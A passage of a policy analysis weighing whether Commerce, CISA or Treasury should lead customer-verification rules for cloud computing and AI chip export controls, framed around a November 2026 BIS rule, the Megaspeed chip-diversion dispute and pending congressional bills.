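Formally, the Commerce Department is already close to being the lead agency for computing power. Executive Order 13984 directs it to propose customer verification rules, and the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has its own powers under the Export Control Reform Act.

The November 2026 rule on overseas data centers follows this division of labor. The Bureau of Industry and Security issued it, takes public comments and decides license applications. The Secretary of Commerce can extend the stricter chip-export requirements beyond the five countries now named, after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. The rule's summary does not mention a role for Treasury in that decision.

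Yet the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said in a press release that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" Treasury and the National Security Council, a strange thing for an agency to say about its own rule. Before the release, The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* had reported, citing two people familiar with the process, that Commerce was finishing the rule and might use it to answer its critics. Both accounts could be true if Treasury and the council took over a draft that BIS had started. BIS may also have wanted some distance from the result. It is unclear who wrote which provisions.

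Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, described the rule as the first policy response to a scandal involving the chipmaker Nvidia and centered on Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese firms. US authorities suspect Megaspeed of diverting Nvidia chips to China, which it denies. According to Lotz (2026), in *Bessent puts Megaspeed heat on Lutnick*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that his department, Defense, State and the US Trade Representative had wanted for months to put Megaspeed on the Entity List, Commerce's list of foreign companies that need a license for American technology, but that "Commerce has the pen."

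Commerce gave a different account in a joint statement with the Justice Department, quoted in ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). It said it had opened an investigation of Megaspeed in 2024. It asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025 and inspected Megaspeed's sites with Singapore's police the next month. The Justice Department then took over the criminal case. President Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China.

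If the delay was a foreign policy choice, as the president says, another lead agency under him might have made the same one. Bessent's account, if right, shows the risk of giving one agency sole authority. Under export regulations, an interagency committee has long decided additions to the Entity List by majority vote, but Commerce chairs the committee and publishes the result. Several departments thought Megaspeed was a risk, but Rogelberg (2026) reported in *Scott Bessent says Treasury wanted to blacklist Megaspeed 'for months'* that only Commerce could impose the restrictions, so the others could not do so in its place. Treasury has its own sanctions, but they usually cut off nearly all business with a company and require a sanctions program that fits the case.

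Commerce's formal authority let it decide when to act against Megaspeed but did not stop officials outside the department from writing its rule. Naming a lead agency in law would probably not change this, because a president can direct any department to accept another's draft. Outside drafting matters to cloud companies because a provider that doesn't know whether its data centers count as "linked" has to ask BIS, whose staff may not have chosen the word.

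### Could Commerce, CISA or Treasury do the job?

| | Commerce | CISA | Treasury |
|---|---|---|---|
| Powers | Can propose customer verification rules under the 2021 order; licenses chip exports | No power to make providers verify customers; will receive incident reports under CIRCIA | Enforces sanctions and banks' verification duties; no general power over how cloud providers check customers |
| Existing contact with cloud providers | Export licenses; comments on the 2024 proposal | Voluntary incident reports and threat warnings | Sanctions cases; the Cloud Executive Steering Group |
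| Staff | The 2024 proposal allowed for two full-time employees | Hundreds of critical vacancies in September 2026, with about 250 hires planned | FinCEN had funding for 350 staff in 2024, mostly for work on financial crime |

Commerce has the best legal claim, but its capacity is doubtful. In 2025 the White House withheld $20 million from BIS, or 10.5 percent of its budget, according to the Washington Trade & Tariff Letter's *BIS Budget Cuts Draw Further Fire*. That implies a total budget of about $190 million for all its work on export controls. Critics also doubt the department's will to enforce the rules. *Cantwell Tells Lutnick* (2026), a release from the Senate Commerce Committee's Democrats, accuses it of failing to enforce its own controls. A broader problem is that Commerce's job includes promoting American exports.

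CISA knows how attackers use rented servers, but it depends on victims calling for help. Some providers might hesitate to call if the agency could also penalize them for failing to check a customer properly. CISA is also short of staff. Geller (2026) reported in *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies* that the agency needed new hires to rebuild core teams and had only an acting director. In November President Trump nominated Michael LoSapio, the security chief of the software company Palantir, to lead it. The Congressional Research Service warns that giving an agency in CISA's position more responsibility without matching funds could be worse than the present fragmentation.

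Treasury has by far the most experience of tracing who owns a company, but it would not necessarily be stricter about chips than Commerce. The Associated Press' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026) reports that Bessent opposed further limits on sales of older Nvidia chips to China, a week after he criticized Commerce over Megaspeed. Moving the job to Treasury because of Bessent's position on one company would also be risky, because the next secretary may hold different views.

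On these facts, Commerce looks like the most practical choice to write the rules, provided it uses Treasury's expertise on ownership and gets far more than two employees.

### A lead agency for verification only

The best argument for a lead agency with a narrow role is that general customer verification hardly exists yet, so Congress could assign it to one agency without dismantling much. That agency would write one procedure for establishing who a customer is and who owns it. Treasury would still decide whom to sanction, BIS would decide which chip rentals need a license, and the Justice Department would enforce rules on sensitive data.

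Suppose a small hosting company gets an order from a Delaware firm owned by a family trust in Macau. Today, the host might have to work out how each program treats the trust, and each agency could give a different answer. With a lead agency, the host would ask once how to record the trust's beneficiaries, then apply each program's restrictions to the same record. This would help small companies most, because they have few lawyers.

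A single lead agency would not guarantee a single test of foreign control, however. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) already uses different tests in its November rule and its affiliates rule. Its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) keeps the affiliates rule on hold until January 10, 2027. If that rule returns, exporters will have to apply both tests. A law would therefore need to require the lead agency to use common definitions in its own rules as well.

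The best argument for leaving authority divided is that a lead agency's failures would affect every program at once. If it put off a decision for diplomatic reasons, everyone else would have to wait. Companies that want looser checks could also concentrate their lobbying on that one agency. And the three departments most involved could write a joint rule, as the two car regulators did, without waiting for Congress or creating a new office.

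These arguments can be partly reconciled because they concern different steps. Collecting the same facts about a customer several times adds little protection, so one agency can decide how providers collect them. A second opinion is valuable when deciding whether a customer is too dangerous to serve, so several agencies should keep the power to refuse. The lead agency would also need a deadline for resolving disputes, with another official able to act if it missed the deadline. Harmless customers would face some extra refusals under this arrangement, which is a reason to limit it to large orders of computing power.

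### What the next Congress could change

The president could give the 2021 order's verification task to Treasury without Congress, because the order rests on presidential emergency powers. Moving export controls out of Commerce would almost certainly take a new law, since the Export Control Reform Act assigns much of the work to the Secretary of Commerce.

At least one senator has raised the idea. Carter (2026), in *Kennedy threatens to strip Lutnick of export controls over China chip scrutiny*, reported on December 6 that John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, had compared Lutnick unfavorably with the previous commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo. Kennedy's complaint is about one official, but a transfer of powers would long outlast Lutnick's time in office.

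Congress is already gathering evidence. Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, was using a legal power to demand information on chip enforcement in July, months before the Megaspeed dispute became public (Senate Banking Committee, 2026, *Warren Invokes Power Under Statute to Require the Trump Administration to Turn*). Kennedy wants Lutnick and Bessent to testify under oath (Mollman, 2026, *John Kennedy Jokes Bessent, Lutnick Could 'Stab Each Other' Over Nvidia Chip*). The U.S. Department of Commerce (2026) has announced that Lutnick will appear voluntarily before the Banking Committee on December 17. Senators could use the hearing to find out who drafted the November rule and why.

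Several pending bills would change how Commerce works and leave it in charge. Like the Peters-Lankford bill, they will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes them first:

- A bill from Senators Marsha Blackburn and Mark Kelly would speed up decisions on the Entity List, as the Ripon Advance's *Blackburn proposes legislation to expedite changes to nation's Entity List* (2026) explains. This addresses the complaint about Megaspeed more directly than a new lead agency would.
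- Another would reform BIS's licensing and set up technical advisory committees, according to Bennet (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate Bill Would Reform Bureau of Industry & Security*.
- Other Senate proposals would let Congress review licenses for advanced chip sales to China, or ask Commerce to track chips after export, ABC News reported.

The new Congress could also write a verification law from scratch. Naming a lead agency would not be enough to reduce fragmentation; the law would also have to make that agency responsible for verification, require the other departments to accept its record, and say which powers they keep. The law would need the president's signature, or two-thirds of both houses to override a veto, and a president may not welcome limits on which department writes a rule.

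Money would be harder to secure than legal authority. In 2025, the White House withheld $20 million that Congress had already approved for BIS. If the same happened to a lead agency, it could keep its legal powers but lose the staff it needed to use them.
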